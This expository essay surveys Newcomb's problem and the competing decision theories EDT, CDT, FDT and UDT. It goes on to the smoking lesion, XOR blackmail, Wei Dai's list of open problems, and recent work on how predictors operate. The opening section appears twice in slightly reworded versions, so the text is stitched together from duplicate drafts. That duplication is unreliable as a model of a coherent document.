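# What Newcomb's problem leaves unsolved in decision theory

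## Newcomb's problem and what it would mean to settle it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Nozick used it to show that two standard principles of choice can conflict. Philosophers still disagree about which principle to follow in such cases.

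### The boxes and the arithmetic

You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before you arrived, a predictor forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box, and left it empty if she expected you to two-box. Then she left. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through a version in which 99% of her past forecasts have been right. You know all this, and you want as much money as you can get.

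| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the figure in the bottom row is $1,000 higher. One act dominates another if it does better whatever the rest of the world is like, and the principle of dominance is to choose the dominant act. So you should take both boxes.

The other principle is to maximise expected utility, which means averaging the possible outcomes of each act, weighted by their probabilities, and taking the act with the higher average. If dollars stand for utility and the weights are the probability of each prediction given what you do, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum, evidently a slip, since they get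 $990,000 from the same probabilities two pages later.) So on this principle you should take one box.

The predictor does not have to be nearly this good. If she is right with probability *p* whichever way you choose, the expected value of one-boxing is $1,000,000*p* and that of two-boxing is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*p*. One-boxing has the higher expected value once *p* passes 0.5005. This is barely better than a coin toss because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

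Someone who favours two boxes will say that these weights are wrong, because the opaque box has already been filled or left empty and nothing you do now affects its contents. Your credence (degree of belief) that it is full, *q*, should therefore be the same in both sums. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000*q* + $1,000(1 − *q*), which simplifies to $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this difference, so on this view two-boxing would be better even if the predictor were perfect.

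The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out what each side finds obvious. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who took two left with $1,000. Two-boxers ask you to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, so you may as well do that without hearing from her. Two-boxers also deny that one-boxers got rich by taking one box. They say the predictor gave one-boxers a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and one-boxers took the smaller sum. In the same way, people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying the better seat did not make them richer.

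The structure of Newcomb's problem also appears in more ordinary situations. The textbook's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which you and a partner can each confess or stay silent. If you both confess, you get five years each, and if you both stay silent, you get one year each. If only one of you confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Whatever your partner does, confessing shortens your own sentence. But suppose that she thinks much as you do, and you are 80% confident that she will choose whatever you choose. Your expected sentence is then 2.4 years if you stay silent and 4 years if you confess. Dominance favors confessing and expected utility favors silence, so the two conflict as they do in Newcomb's problem, but without a predictor. A *Newcomblike problem* is a decision problem of this kind, in which your choice is correlated with something that matters to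 you but does not cause it.

### Four theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. Its formula is

EDT value of A = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

where A is an act, the Sᵢ are states of the world that exclude one another and together cover every case, and U(A & Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A in state Sᵢ. P(Sᵢ | A) is ordinary conditional probability, P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A). With the two predictions as the states, this formula gives the $990,000 and the $11,000. It asks, in effect, how good the news would be if you learned that you had done A. The ratio has no value when P(A) is zero, which makes trouble for an agent that is already certain of its own choice.

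Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Robert Stalnaker suggested one way to write it in a 1972 letter to David Lewis:

CDT value of A = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here A > Sᵢ is the conditional "if A were done, Sᵢ would obtain", and only this term differs from the EDT formula. Taking one box would not affect what the predictor foresaw, so the probability of the conditional is just your credence that she foresaw one box. This credence is the *q* of the earlier sum, and two-boxing follows. Lewis and Brian Skyrms wrote versions without such conditionals. In Lewis's version, you average over full hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on your act, weighting each by your credence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the versions as equivalent wherever their background assumptions hold.

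Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, is the view that you should choose as if you were setting the output of the function that you and any accurate model of you both compute. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336, though neither affects the other. The agent and the predictor's model of her are related in the same way. So when an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, she supposes that her decision procedure yields "two boxes" wherever anyone runs it, including in the predictor's head, and that the opaque box is therefore probably empty. She calculates the same expected values as an EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box. But she would ignore a merely statistical correlation that an EDT agent would take into account.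 Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the two outputs *subjunctive dependence*. It includes causal dependence, but also acausal dependence, in which your choice bears on another event without causing it, as it does here with the prediction.

Wei Dai developed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the web forum LessWrong. Under UDT, you should follow the policy that looks best from a prior held before your observations, where a policy assigns an act to every observation you might make. An agent who wakes up not knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday acts, in the words of *Another attempt to explain UDT*, as "all your copies at once". In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, you see nothing that bears on the prediction before you choose, so the policy is a single act, and UDT recommends taking one box. Choosing a policy can differ from choosing a single act when you see such evidence first.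 FDT is closely related to UDT, and in the formulation that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, FDT agents also choose among policies.

### Agreement on what?

Settling Newcomb's problem could mean agreeing on whether to take one box or both, on the decision theory that supports that choice, or on why that theory is correct. Philosophers are some way from agreeing on the first, which is the easiest of the three.

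In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.03% of the 1,071 philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The preference for two boxes was stronger among the 48 decision theorists in the survey, of whom 73% chose two boxes and 21% one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a discussion of the data on LessWrong. That gap is wide, though 48 people is a small sample.

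Even if everyone agreed on how many boxes to take, they could still disagree about which decision theory is correct and about nearly every other Newcomblike problem. EDT, FDT and UDT agents all take one box. But if both boxes were transparent and the million were visible, an EDT agent would take both, while an FDT agent would still take only the million. Agreement on two-boxing wouldn't single out a theory either. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey each refined EDT so that its agents take both boxes, and some philosophers who accept two-boxing reject causal principles of choice and look for noncausal ones that give the same answer.

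Agreement on the theory is worth more, since a theory covers cases nobody has thought of yet. But people can share a theory and still disagree about what makes it correct. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey includes two recent defences of CDT. Bacon argues that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, while Nielsen argues that only CDT respects the value of information. Someone could accept CDT for Bacon's reason without accepting Nielsen's.

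One-boxers have the same trouble. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts the concrete recommendations that FDT and UDT are known for, but denies that they belong to decision theory and attributes them to something more like cooperation with your past self. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* summarises an essay by Greene that takes a "success-first" approach, which rates decision theories by how well they bring about what is of ultimate value under certain idealised conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were not the one whose followers do best. Most causal decision theorists reject that test because they hold that a predictor can reward irrationality, in which case the winnings are not evidence of good reasoning.

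I think this last disagreement is the important one, which is why a settlement that left it alone would be a thin one.

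## Newcomb's problem and what it would mean to settle it

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Nozick used it to show that two standard principles of choice can conflict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Philosophers still disagree about which principle an agent should follow when they do.

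### The boxes and the arithmetic

You face two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before you arrived, a predictor forecast your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box, and left it empty if she expected you to two-box. Then she went away. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), 99% of her past forecasts have been right. You know all this, and you want as much money as you can get.

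| | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the bottom figure is $1,000 more than the top one. One act dominates another if it does better whatever the state of the world, and the principle of dominance is to choose the dominant act. By this principle, you should take both boxes.

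The other principle is to maximise expected utility, which means taking the act whose possible outcomes have the higher average utility, weighted by their probabilities. If dollars stand for utility and the weights are the probabilities of each prediction given what you do, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So by this principle you should take one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for the first sum, evidently a slip, since they later get $990,000 from the same probabilities.)

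One-boxing can have the higher expected value even if the predictor is much less accurate. If she is right with probability *p* whichever way you choose, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000*p* and two-boxing $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*p*. One-boxing comes out ahead once *p* passes 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. The threshold is so low because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

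Someone who favours two boxes will reply that these are the wrong weights. The opaque box is already full or empty, and nothing you do now affects which. Your credence (degree of belief) *q* that it is full should therefore be the same in both sums. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000*q*, and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000*q* + $1,000(1 − *q*), which simplifies to $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 whatever *q* is. The predictor's accuracy doesn't enter the comparison, so on this view two-boxing is better even if the predictor is perfect.

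The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out what each side finds obvious. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, while most of those who took two left with a thousand. Two-boxers ask you to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to do well. She will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full. Since you already know what she will say, you may as well take both without asking her. Two-boxers add that the one-boxers' wealth doesn't show they chose well, just as people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but not because of where they sit. The one-boxers who got rich had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and they took the smaller sum.

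The same structure appears in more ordinary situations. The textbook's example is a prisoner's dilemma. You and a partner can each confess or stay silent. If both of you confess, you get five years each; if both stay silent, you get one year each; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. Whatever your partner does, confessing shortens your sentence. But suppose she thinks much as you do, and you are 80% confident that she will choose whatever you choose. Your expected sentence is then 2.4 years if you stay silent and 4 years if you confess. Dominance and expected utility conflict again, this time without a predictor. A *Newcomblike problem* is a decision problem in which your choice is correlated with, but does not cause, something that matters to you.

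### Four theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act on whose performance you would expect the best outcome. Its formula is

EDT value of A = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

where A is an act, the Sᵢ are states of the world that exclude one another and together cover every case, and U(A & Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A in state Sᵢ. P(Sᵢ | A) is ordinary conditional probability, P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A). With the two predictions as the states, this formula gives the $990,000 and the $11,000. It measures, in effect, how good the news would be if you learned that you had done A. The ratio has no value when P(A) is zero, which makes trouble for an agent that is already certain of its own choice.

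Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Robert Stalnaker suggested one way to write it in a 1972 letter to David Lewis:

CDT value of A = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here A > Sᵢ is the conditional "if A were done, Sᵢ would obtain", and only this term differs from the EDT formula. Taking one box would not change what the predictor foresaw, so the probability of the conditional is just your credence that she foresaw one box. This credence is the *q* in the earlier sum, and two-boxing follows. Lewis and Brian Skyrms wrote versions without such conditionals. In Lewis's, you average over full hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on your act, weighting each by your credence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the versions as giving the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions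 hold.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), on which you should choose as if fixing the output of the function that both you and any accurate model of you compute. They give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both will show 7336, though neither affects the other. The agent and the predictor's model of her are related in the same way. So when an FDT agent considers taking both boxes, she supposes that her decision procedure yields "two boxes" in the predictor's head as well as her own, and that the opaque box is therefore probably empty. She calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and takes one box. Unlike an EDT agent, though, she would ignore a merely statistical correlation. She relies on *subjunctive dependence*, which includes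 causal dependence but also acausal dependence, in which a choice bears on another event without causing it, as her choice bears on the prediction.

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the web forum LessWrong. A UDT agent follows the policy that looks best from the prior she held before making any observations, where a policy assigns an act to each observation she might make. If she wakes up not knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday, she reasons as "all your copies at once", in the words of *Another attempt to explain UDT*. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, she sees nothing that bears on the prediction before she chooses, so her policy is a single act, taking one box. The difference between choosing a policy and choosing an act matters when she receives evidence before she chooses. UDT is closely related to FDT, whose agents also choose among policies in the formulation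 that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

### Agreement on what?

Settling Newcomb's problem could mean agreeing on which choice is rational, on the theory that yields that answer, or on why that theory is the right one. Philosophers are some way from agreeing on even the easiest of these.

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020 show 39.03% of 1,071 philosophers accepting or leaning towards two boxes, 31.19% towards one, and 30.81% giving some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Two boxes had a much wider lead among the decision theorists in the survey, although there were only 48 of them. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one.

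Even if everyone agreed on how many boxes to take, they could still disagree about which decision theory is correct and about many other Newcomblike problems. EDT, FDT and UDT all recommend taking one box, but if both boxes were transparent and you could see the million, an EDT agent would take both and an FDT agent would take only the million. People who agree on two-boxing could also hold different theories. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey each developed refinements of EDT that recommend two-boxing, and some philosophers who accept two-boxing reject causal principles of choice and look for noncausal ones that give the same answer.

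Agreement on the theory is worth more, since a theory covers cases nobody has thought of yet. But people can share a theory and still disagree about what makes it correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey includes two recent defences of CDT that rest on quite different grounds. Bacon argues that only CDT maximises the expectation of actual value, while Nielsen argues that only CDT respects the value of information. Someone could accept CDT for Bacon's reason without accepting Nielsen's.

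One-boxers have the same trouble. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts that theory's concrete recommendations but argues that they come from something more like cooperation with your past self, not from decision theory. Greene, whose essay features in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, takes a "success-first" approach, which rates decision theories by how well they bring about what is of ultimate value under certain idealised conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that it would be strange if followers of the correct theory of rationality did not do best.

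Causal decision theorists reject that test. They hold that a predictor can reward irrationality, in which case the winnings are no evidence of good reasoning. Agreeing on how many boxes to take would not settle this disagreement. Anyone who judges theories by results must explain any case where followers of their favoured theory do worse than followers of its rivals, and anyone who refuses to judge by results needs some other test.

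### Seven problems in place of one

Wei Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, took stock of the line of work he had helped to start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper, had presented FDT as a clear advance. Dai suggested that it might have interested more academic philosophers as a sign that decision theory is more deeply puzzling than anyone had realised. There used to be one major open problem, Newcomb's, or the contest between EDT and CDT. Now, he wrote, there were "a whole bunch more". He soon decided that he had been unfair to MIRI, since UDT had looked like a clear advance to him too in the early days, when it seemed to handle several puzzles at once. The list stood. In plain words, it runs:

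1. Values that refer to oneself do not survive an agent's own reflection, and UDT escapes this only by assuming that agents have no such values, though humans seem to.
2. Agents may race to commit themselves before others do, even in the order of their reasoning, and nobody knows how to make an agent updateless about what it learns by reasoning alone.
3. UDT turns rival views about self-locating belief (belief about which person, copy or moment you are) into different preferences, and it is unclear whether that is right or where the preferences would come from.
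4. If a few unidentified CDT agents live among many UDT agents, and random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the CDT agents do better.
5. Game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
6. UDT agents can read their own source code and inputs and so work out which other agents' choices go with theirs; humans cannot, and need some other way.
7. It is unclear how to define what would follow if a decision procedure gave a certain output, and whether any definition leads to reasonable decisions.

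As far as Dai knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of these problems, and he was not certain the list was complete. He also wrote that he was "really not sure" UDT was even on the right track. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, paraphrased this more bluntly, saying that UDT might have been a wrong turn entirely. Dai called this a bit stronger than he would have put it, "but basically yes". Because Dai originated UDT, his doubts are a good reason not to treat it as established, though they do not refute it. Kosoy herself thinks that later work supports the intuition behind UDT and that all seven problems reduce to two questions in her own research.

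A causal decision theorist could reply that most of the items on the list concern UDT or its relatives, so they may be problems only for one particular answer to Newcomb's problem, and two-boxers need not solve them. Someone who holds that only causal consequences matter doesn't need to define what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output. But this reply doesn't cover two issues that arose independently of UDT: people cared about themselves in particular, and they argued about how to reason when they might be one of several copies.

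Any settlement of Newcomb's problem therefore raises two questions. The first is whether deeper problems would remain or would disappear along with the theory that raised them. The second is whether any that remain are separate problems, as Dai's list suggests, or one problem in several forms.

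## Why agreement on one box does not settle the theory

People who agree on taking one box can still disagree about why. They may take one box because it is good news (EDT), because it fixes the output of a function the predictor also computed (FDT), or because it is the policy they would have chosen beforehand (UDT). In other cases, these reasons lead to different choices.

### The smoking lesion

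Brian Skyrms's smoking lesion problem, from 1980, is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. Some people there have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Of the people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. You can't tell whether you have the lesion, and you have to decide whether to smoke. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to you and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

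Apart from the labels, this is Newcomb's problem. Refraining corresponds to taking one box, smoking to taking both, and staying alive to finding the opaque box full. If smokers always have the lesion and non-smokers never do, the EDT values are the same as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so an EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because her chance of cancer is the same whatever she does and smoking adds $1,000.

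Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a consistent person has to treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem alike, and must either take both boxes and smoke or take one box and refrain. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) takes one box and smokes, because the predictor worked out what she would do and the lesion did not. In the formal version, she has either a smoke-lover's decision function or an indifferent person's, and can't tell which. Supposing that the smoke-lover's function returns "smoke" doesn't change her probability *p* of having the lesion. She gains $1,000 if that function controls her act, so the expected payoff from smoking is higher by $1,000*p*.

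Yudkowsky argues for treating Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem differently, based on what CDT agents themselves want. A CDT agent would accept an offer to bind herself, before the prediction, to taking one box, since this makes the million much more likely. She would refuse an offer to bind herself, before the cancer spreads, to not smoking, since it does nothing for her chances of survival. So the two problems differ even by her own standards. A two-boxer can grant this and still reply that binding yourself before the prediction is a different act from choosing after it.

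The smoking lesion is a poor case against EDT. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, smoking would no longer correlate with the lesion, and the EDT agent's probabilities would be false. For them to be true, she must live among people who decide in some other way and not find out that they do. She must also be unsure of her own desires, which Ellery Eells thought contrived. Yudkowsky and Soares agree and recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

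### What you know about yourself

Eells had a defence of EDT as well as a complaint. It relies on the idea of screening off: one fact screens off a second from a third if, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more about the third. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, gives the example of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Among people who have the gene, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often:

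P(cancer | gene & smoking) = P(cancer | gene & no smoking)

You can't see the gene, but you can notice the desire to smoke that it causes, which Eells called a "tickle". Once you have noticed it, smoking gives you no further evidence about whether you have the gene. EDT therefore permits an agent who pays attention to her own desires to smoke. Richard Jeffrey got a similar result by having the agent take into account that she has already decided. Vassend regards both approaches as ways for EDT to imitate causal reasoning, since in effect they hold the common cause fixed.

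As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, this is also the reasoning by which Eells's version of EDT comes to recommend two boxes.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives an example in which EDT recommends taking both boxes even though the predictor is usually right. Every participant chooses at random, half with an 80% probability of taking one box and half with a 20% probability. The predictor can always tell which group a participant is in but can't foresee the random outcome, so she predicts one box for everyone in the 80% group and two boxes for everyone else. She is right 80% of the time. If that record is all you know, one-boxing has an expected value of $800,000 under EDT and two-boxing $201,000. But if you know that you belong to the 80% group, you also know that she predicted one box and that the million is there. Taking one box then gets you $1,000,000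 and taking both gets you $1,001,000. EDT now agrees with CDT because the predictor, though still as accurate as before, knows nothing about your choice that you don't.

In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation with colleagues and two philosophers from the foundation Open Philanthropy, MIRI researcher Abram Demski argues that what an EDT agent learns to do depends on how good the predictor is. If it predicts her act better than she can, she will learn that her act is evidence about what is in the box, and she will take one box. If it predicts no better than she can, her self-knowledge screens off the correlation between her act and the prediction, and she will learn to take both. Demski expects CDT agents to learn the same choices, because no experiment they could run with a perfect predictor would show that the act and the prediction are causally unrelated. He admits that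 this rests on contentious assumptions about how CDT agents learn. In *CDT=EDT?* he goes further and argues that the two theories are the same in the cases that should matter most.

If this is right, "EDT takes one box" is only true of some predictors, and you can't identify which ones from a 99% record alone. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) objects that the tickle defence solves the problem only by dismissing it, because an agent with that much self-knowledge doesn't believe the conditional probabilities that define Newcomb's problem and so never faces one. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't help an evidential one-boxer much, because her reason for one-boxing still depends on her not knowing herself too well.

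### XOR blackmail

Self-knowledge does not help in XOR blackmail, a problem Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether you have termites and predicts what you would do if she wrote to you asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't. The letter explains all this. You receive it and must decide whether to pay.

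An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying means she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while refusing means she has them and loses $1,000,000. Knowing her own desires, or even knowing that she is going to pay, doesn't change this, because the letter ties her act to the termites. A CDT agent whose credence in termites is *t* refuses, because she expects to lose $1,000,000*t* by refusing and $1,000 more by paying.

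An FDT agent also refuses, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she and the CDT agent would give different accounts of what would have happened if they had paid. If each has termites, the CDT agent says that the letter would still have come and she would have lost $1,001,000. That would make the letter false, although the predictor never errs. The FDT agent says that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter, and she would have had termites anyway.

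You can check the refusal by comparing people who would pay with people who wouldn't. Both groups get termites equally often. Payers receive the letter only when their houses are sound, and then they lose $1,000. Refusers receive it only when their houses are infested, and they pay nothing. If *t* is now the chance of termites before any letter, being a payer costs an extra $1,000(1 − *t*) on average and protects nobody's house. (*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in defence of FDT, puts the extra cost at a full $1,000 by charging payers with termites as well. But they never get a letter.)

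| | CDT | EDT | EDT with the tickle defence | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

No two columns in the table are the same, and EDT and FDT agree only on Newcomb's problem. This is why *Cheating Death in Damascus* argues that EDT gets some right answers for the wrong reason. An EDT agent takes into account every correlation between her act and the world. This leads her to take one box and win the million, but it also leads her to pay the blackmailer.

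EDT and FDT can disagree even in a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor looks only at eye colour, and 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this will also take both, since the prediction doesn't depend on her decision function. An EDT agent who knows she has blue eyes will do the same, because she already knows what the predictor concluded. But if she doesn't know her eye colour, and nearly everyone with brown eyes takes one box, she will take one box, because doing so is evidence that her eyes are brown and that the predictor expected her to take one.

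### Three axes

EDT's trouble in the blackmail case may come from when the agent chooses, rather than from the kind of "if" EDT uses. Demski argues for this possibility in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. If an EDT agent chooses a policy before any letter arrives, she plans to refuse, because at that point planning to pay is no evidence about termites.

Scott Garrabrant, then also at MIRI, separates such questions in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* by placing theories on three axes:

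- whether you think of yourself as an algorithm or as a physical object;
- whether you evaluate your options with conditional probabilities, as in EDT, or with causal counterfactuals, as in CDT;
- whether you are updateless or choose in the light of everything you have observed.

Several of the eight possible positions recommend taking one box. Garrabrant reads the FDT paper as mainly an argument for thinking of yourself as an algorithm. Rob Bensinger says the paper was also meant to favour updatelessness and to stay neutral between conditionals and counterfactuals, but it used counterfactuals to explain FDT because that seemed easier for philosophers to follow. Bensinger quotes Soares as recalling that Wei Dai, who originated UDT, declined to be a co-author partly because he preferred ordinary conditioning, extended to uncertainty about logic. So Dai and the proponents of FDT agree on taking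 one box, and on much else, but disagree about why it is the right choice.

Demski thinks "algorithm or physical object" conflates three positions. You can identify with your single body and evaluate what it does. You can identify with all your instances, including the predictor's model of you, and evaluate an act as if all of them performed it. Or you can identify with your policy and evaluate the whole policy.

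Someone who identifies with all her instances can get the ordinary Newcomb's problem right and still be confused when both boxes are transparent. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes that version, the predictor supplies the million if and only if she predicted that you would take one box upon seeing the million. The predictor is responding to your policy, which is easy to miss if you only evaluate acts. Demski thinks this confusion was once common on LessWrong. Evaluating policies also isn't the same as being updateless, since you could evaluate them using everything you now know. He says that counterfactual mugging, a case about paying for a coin toss you have already lost, distinguishes the two.

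Demski considers only the algorithm axis more or less settled among people who have thought about it much, and that is a judgement about his own circle. The choice between conditionals and counterfactuals is harder to test. Garrabrant thinks EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner and CDT is "an uglier thing" that gives the same answers in ideal conditions. But real agents are never in ideal conditions, and CDT may work better for them. He says that once both theories are updateless, they differ only if the agent has strange beliefs about itself.

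Demski had built such an agent in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* to repair the smoking lesion problem. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. One kind values smoking at +10 and the other at −1, and both value being destroyed at −100. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers to find and destroy every robot of the first kind, whether or not it smokes. The robots use their own values to calculate what to do, but the part of them that holds beliefs has no access to those values. They also occasionally smoke at random.

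A CDT smoke-lover smokes, since abstaining won't save it from destruction. An EDT smoke-lover treats smoking as evidence that it is on the list of robots to be destroyed. In equilibrium, EDT smoke-lovers smoke about one and a half times as often as the random rate. At that rate, smoking raises a robot's estimate of its own chance of destruction from 50% to 60%, and the expected loss of 10 cancels the pleasure of smoking. These robots therefore give up nearly all their smoking and are still destroyed. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help, because there is no standpoint with less information from which to choose.

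A commenter soon showed that different payoffs reverse this example, which had seemed to make the case for counterfactuals that the original smoking lesion failed to make. In the commenter's version, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking if the hunter is coming and loses 90 if not. At even odds, a CDT smoke-lover values smoking at −40 and abstains, although the hunter is coming for every smoke-lover and it would have gained 10 by smoking. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would choose to smoke, so it smokes. Another commenter defended the CDT answer as sensible caution in a robot that doesn't know what it is. Demski concedes that he has described a badly designed agent. I think the example shows that neither kind of "if" is safe when an agent can't see what is driving its own choice.

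### How the prediction is made

Two papers from 2026 focus instead on how the predictor works. Neal, a statistician, thinks the debate has gone on so long because people don't consider the problem in concrete terms. He describes a predictor that someone with enough money and few scruples could set up today. It only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. It sorts participants into categories, such as college-educated people with high blood pressure, and looks up what earlier participants in each category did.

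A genuine Newcomb problem has to meet a condition that most statements of the problem leave out. Given your choice, nothing else you know may change your probability that the prediction is right. This condition rules out Eells's self-aware agent, and it is easy to break by accident. Neal takes an example from Viger, Hefer and Viger in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. If she is new to philosophy and doesn't know what the others do, the problem may be genuine. But if she used to be a military intelligence officer, she may think herself so unusual that she can infer little from the predictor's record with philosophy students.

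Neal argues that you should take both boxes when the condition holds and the predictor is realistic in this way. He thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating your thoughts, in which case you could be the simulation. Your choice might then cause the million to be there, so CDT itself would recommend taking one box. He concludes that CDT is right in every version of the problem.

The argument for realistic predictors depends heavily on intuition, and a committed EDT agent who meets the argument's condition will still calculate that taking one box is better. The argument about simulation assumes that a simulated mind would be conscious in the way you are. These cases also do not clearly favour CDT over FDT, because an FDT agent would take one box against a simulator and both boxes against a predictor whose categories were unrelated to how she reasons, as in the eye-colour case.

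Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers say one theory outperforms another without saying how they are measuring performance. He proposes measuring it by the average payoff if a policymaker could make the whole population follow a given theory. This requires a causal model with separate variables for a person's background, decision theory, beliefs and act, and for the prediction. The model must also specify whether the decision theory affects the prediction.

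Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one, and let Δ be how much likelier a prediction of two boxes becomes if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. Suppose that CDT agents take both boxes and EDT agents take one. CDT then gains *x* per person from the extra box and loses *z*Δ from the boxes left empty, so it does better only if

Δ < *x*/*z*

With the usual sums of money, *x*/*z* is 0.001. If a predictor is right with probability *p* under either theory, then Δ = 2*p* − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when *p* exceeds 0.5005. The evidential calculation gives the same threshold, but it uses a correlation with the act, whereas Δ measures an effect of the theory.

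The difference matters because you can't work out Δ from a predictor's record. If she goes only by age, sex and education, retraining the population won't change her predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT does better. If she reads eye movements or brain activity, her predictions may change with the retraining, and EDT may do better. Both predictors could have the same record with people as they are now. The smoking lesion has no predictor through whom the agents' decision theory could affect the outcome. Sjölander proves that CDT never does worse than EDT in that case if the agents' beliefs are accurate.

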